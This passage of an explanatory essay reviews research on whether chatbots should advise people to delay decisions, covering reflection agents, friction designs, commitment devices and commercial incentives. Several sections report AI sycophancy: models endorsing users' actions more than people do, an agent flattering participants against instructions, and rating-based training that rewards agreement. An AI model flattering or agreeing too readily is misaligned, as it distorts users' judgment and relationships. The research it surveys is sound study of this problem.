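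Questions meant to make the user think may work differently from these, which were meant to help the assistant. The longest test of such questions was a randomized trial by Serena Soh and others, in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their career plans. Some talked to an agent based on GPT-4o, while others answered nearly identical questions in an ordinary survey form. In the larger of its two studies, which 224 people completed, those who had talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful.

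To find out why, Nepal, Soh and colleagues analyzed all 17,930 conversation turns from both studies (*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, 2026). The survey asked for each decision once, while the agent asked again when people hesitated. The most doubt at the end was reported by the people it pressed most often. The agent also praised participants in half of its turns, despite instructions not to flatter them, but the praise was not linked to any of the outcomes.

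Pressing people may have caused their doubts, or doubtful people may have hesitated more and so been pressed more. It's impossible to tell which from this trial, because the researchers didn't randomly choose whom the agent would press. It is also unclear whether more doubt was bad. Someone with a poor career plan ought to become less committed to it, and a month later the agent's users had explored a wider range of careers. But they reported a slightly weaker sense of purpose at the end of the program.

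Nepal and colleagues recommend that such agents limit how often they ask for a decision, and accept it when someone declines to make one. This somewhat supports letting people wait, but not telling them to wait. A person who says "I don't know yet" may be better off if the chatbot accepts that answer.

A chatbot also has trouble telling who needs more time. Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026), in *Why This and Not That?*, studied 62 people making a major life decision. Whenever their reflection agent detected that someone was concentrating on one side of the decision, such as practical constraints, and neglecting another, such as feelings, it asked why. In 28% of 232 such moments, the person had deliberately decided what mattered most. In 20%, they described a personal tendency, such as rationalizing negative emotions instead of confronting them. Advice to think longer might help in the second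 case but would waste time in the first, and the agent couldn't tell from people's behavior which case it was.

Withholding the answer altogether is a more drastic option. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people do short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One made users draft their own answer before it replied, and another responded only with questions. All six took longer than an ordinary chatbot and felt like more work, but they gave people a stronger sense that the result was their own. That could matter for a personal decision, which people have to live with and may have to defend to their families. But people may feel this way about anything that takes them more effort.

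Chen and Gero had also considered a chatbot that held back its reply for a long time. Although they wanted to slow people down, they dropped the idea because a long wait with nothing to do seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment.

### Advice that agrees with the user

Advice to wait often disappoints someone who has already made up their mind, so experiments on AI that agrees with users might help predict how people will react to it. Researchers call an AI sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

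In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's behavior as either reasonable or unreasonable. Those who talked to the agreeing version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

They also liked the agreeing version more. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same research, reports that its ratings in this experiment were 9% higher for quality, 8% for trust in its competence, and 13% for people's likelihood of using it again for similar questions.

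These figures compare agreement with outright disagreement. Most people would expect a sensible adviser to do something in between, and the preference for agreement might be smaller against that alternative. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by adding a neutral AI that presented several points of view. Each of 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels, and then chose one to continue with. They chose the agreeing AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

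Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the fourth outcome, because people chose an AI after trying the alternatives. Those who chose the agreeing AI said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The remaining 45% chose an AI that did not simply take their side, and those who picked the challenging one were more likely to call its advice objective. So a large minority will choose an adviser that doesn't flatter them, at least for a free conversation in a study.

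An AI that agrees with people can also shorten their deliberation. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 592 people, those who had talked to the agreeing AI felt more strongly that they had discussed their situation enough. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the agreeing AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral AI). People liked the agreeing AI and meant to follow its advice, but it doesn't seem to have made them better off.

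None of this shows that people dislike advice to wait, since that advice can itself be a form of agreement:

| The user is inclined to | Chatbot advises acting now | Chatbot advises waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Wait | Disagrees | Agrees |

In the experiments on conflicts, agreement made people less willing to apologize. A flattering chatbot could therefore encourage users to put off acting, as well as to make immediate decisions such as quitting.

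A company could still wrongly conclude from its ratings that users dislike waiting. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who ask about a decision are inclined to act now and 30 are inclined to wait. They all rate advice they agree with at 6 out of 7 and advice they disagree with at 5. Advice to act now then averages 5.7, and advice to wait averages 5.3. A model trained to earn higher ratings would learn to recommend acting now more often, even though none of these users minds waiting as such.

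Cheng and colleagues warn that training on immediate satisfaction could increase flattery. To learn whether people dislike the delay or only the disagreement, a researcher would have to record which way each person leaned, then randomly assign them advice to decide now or advice to wait.

### People who choose to be held back

Outside AI, some people choose in advance to limit their own later choices. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports the classic experiment, in which a bank in the Philippines offered 710 customers a savings account that locked their money until a date or target amount they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so the lock was its main attraction. About 28% opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers who received the offer than in a comparison group.

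The experiment covers three of the four outcomes: people chose the restriction beforehand, kept to it, and saved more. But 72% turned it down. The savers had also already decided to save, and the account protected that decision from temptation, whereas a chatbot user who can't choose between two jobs has no decision to protect yet.

The bank's lock was also binding, whereas a chatbot can only recommend a delay. A closer comparison is with apps that people install to slow themselves down. One of these, one sec, makes users pause before a distracting app opens and then asks whether they still want to open it. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 of its users for six weeks and found that they backed out 36% of the time. This shows that a short pause can change what willing people do, but because these users had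 already chosen the app, it doesn't show how many people would want one. Chen and Gero report that such tools have also repeatedly annoyed and frustrated users.

Both examples suggest that people accept a delay more readily if they set the rule themselves before temptation arises. A user could similarly tell a chatbot in January never to recommend a purchase of more than $500 until the following day. If they wanted a bicycle above that price in June, the chatbot's advice to wait would be based on their own rule rather than its opinion of them.

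Such a setting would also be a good way to measure demand. The share of users who turned it on would show how many choose the advice beforehand, and the share who left it on after it first delayed a purchase would show how many still wanted it. Charging randomly varied prices for the setting would show how much people would pay for the restraint.

Legal cooling-off periods are weaker evidence. Shoppers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but the law gives them this right automatically, so it doesn't show that they would have chosen it. It also doesn't make them wait, since they can buy the goods and try them at home before deciding whether to keep them. A chatbot that reminded people of return deadlines might give them most of the benefit of a delay without asking them to postpone anything.

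### What OpenAI tells users and what it tells shops

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that when someone asks about a personal decision, such as whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer but should help the person think it through by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. A few days earlier, it had launched a study mode that leads students through a problem with questions instead of giving them the solution.

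People don't ask for break reminders, so the number shown wouldn't measure demand. Use of study mode is better evidence, because students have to turn it on and can turn it off whenever they want the answer. But students who use it want to learn how to solve the problem, while most people with a decision to make only want to get that decision right.

The policy of asking questions, rather than advising people to wait, could lead them to decide sooner. People questioned by Zheng and colleagues' assistant felt better understood and then checked less. Someone who spends ten minutes answering ChatGPT's questions about a relationship may feel ready to end it that evening.

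A year later, OpenAI said it had updated GPT-5.6 Sol to offer "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". It said that factual errors in answers to financial, medical and legal questions were 68% less common in a test than with an earlier model, but it published nothing on whether users made better decisions. In its example of an improved answer, about a bike ride to the beach, the reply opened with "Yes" and left out details the rider didn't need. That suits a low-stakes question, and it suggests OpenAI thinks people want a clear recommendation on everyday matters.

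A week later, OpenAI pitched Ultrafast to online shops as a way to answer customers' questions and fix checkout problems "while the shopper is still deciding, before hesitation becomes an abandoned cart". In this pitch, hesitation is a problem for shops, and it is worth paying extra for a faster model to end it sooner.

The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, since a breakup is a bigger decision than buying a pair of shoes. A quick answer also helps a shopper who only needs a fact, such as whether a jacket is waterproof. But other shoppers hesitate because they aren't sure they can afford the jacket, and a shop has little reason to help them think about that.

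### Who pays for the advice

Whether the shop gains from quick answers depends partly on how many buyers return what they bought. Suppose quick answers lead 30 more hesitant shoppers to buy, and the shop earns $20 on each item they keep and loses $15 on each one they return. If ten of them return the item, the shop gains $250. If 20 do, it loses $100 and would have done better to let them think overnight. A shop with free returns and many regretful customers could therefore profit from advising them to wait. A shop that doesn't accept returns would never profit from that advice, although its customers need it more.

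An advertiser's interest in a quick decision depends on how it pays. If it pays for each sale, both the advertiser and the chatbot company do best when the user buys immediately. If it pays each time someone sees an advertisement, a user who comes back every evening for a week to discuss the same sofa is worth more to the company than one who decides in five minutes. The company might encourage delay in order to show more advertisements, whether or not waiting helps the user choose a better sofa.

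Subscribers pay the same fee whatever they decide and whenever they decide it, so a company that makes its money from subscriptions loses no sale when it recommends waiting. But it needs them to renew, and by then some of them will know how their decision turned out, unlike people who rate an answer on the spot. That should favor good advice over pleasant advice. However, a subscriber who waited and lost an apartment will remember it, while one who waited and avoided a bad lease may never learn how bad it was. Advice to wait could therefore lose a company subscribers even if it was right more often than not.

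The meal experiment would give employers little reason to buy friction, even though they look like the most promising customers for it. They bear the consequences of their employees' mistakes and don't have to sit through the pauses. In 100 decisions like those in the experiment, friction would lead to about five more right choices in the 25 cases where the AI was wrong, and about four fewer in the 75 where it was right. A 30-second pause before each decision would also take 50 minutes in total, or $33 of working time at $40 an hour. Employers would do better to reserve the pause for cases where the AI is likely to be wrong or a mistake would be expensive, if they can identify them in advance.
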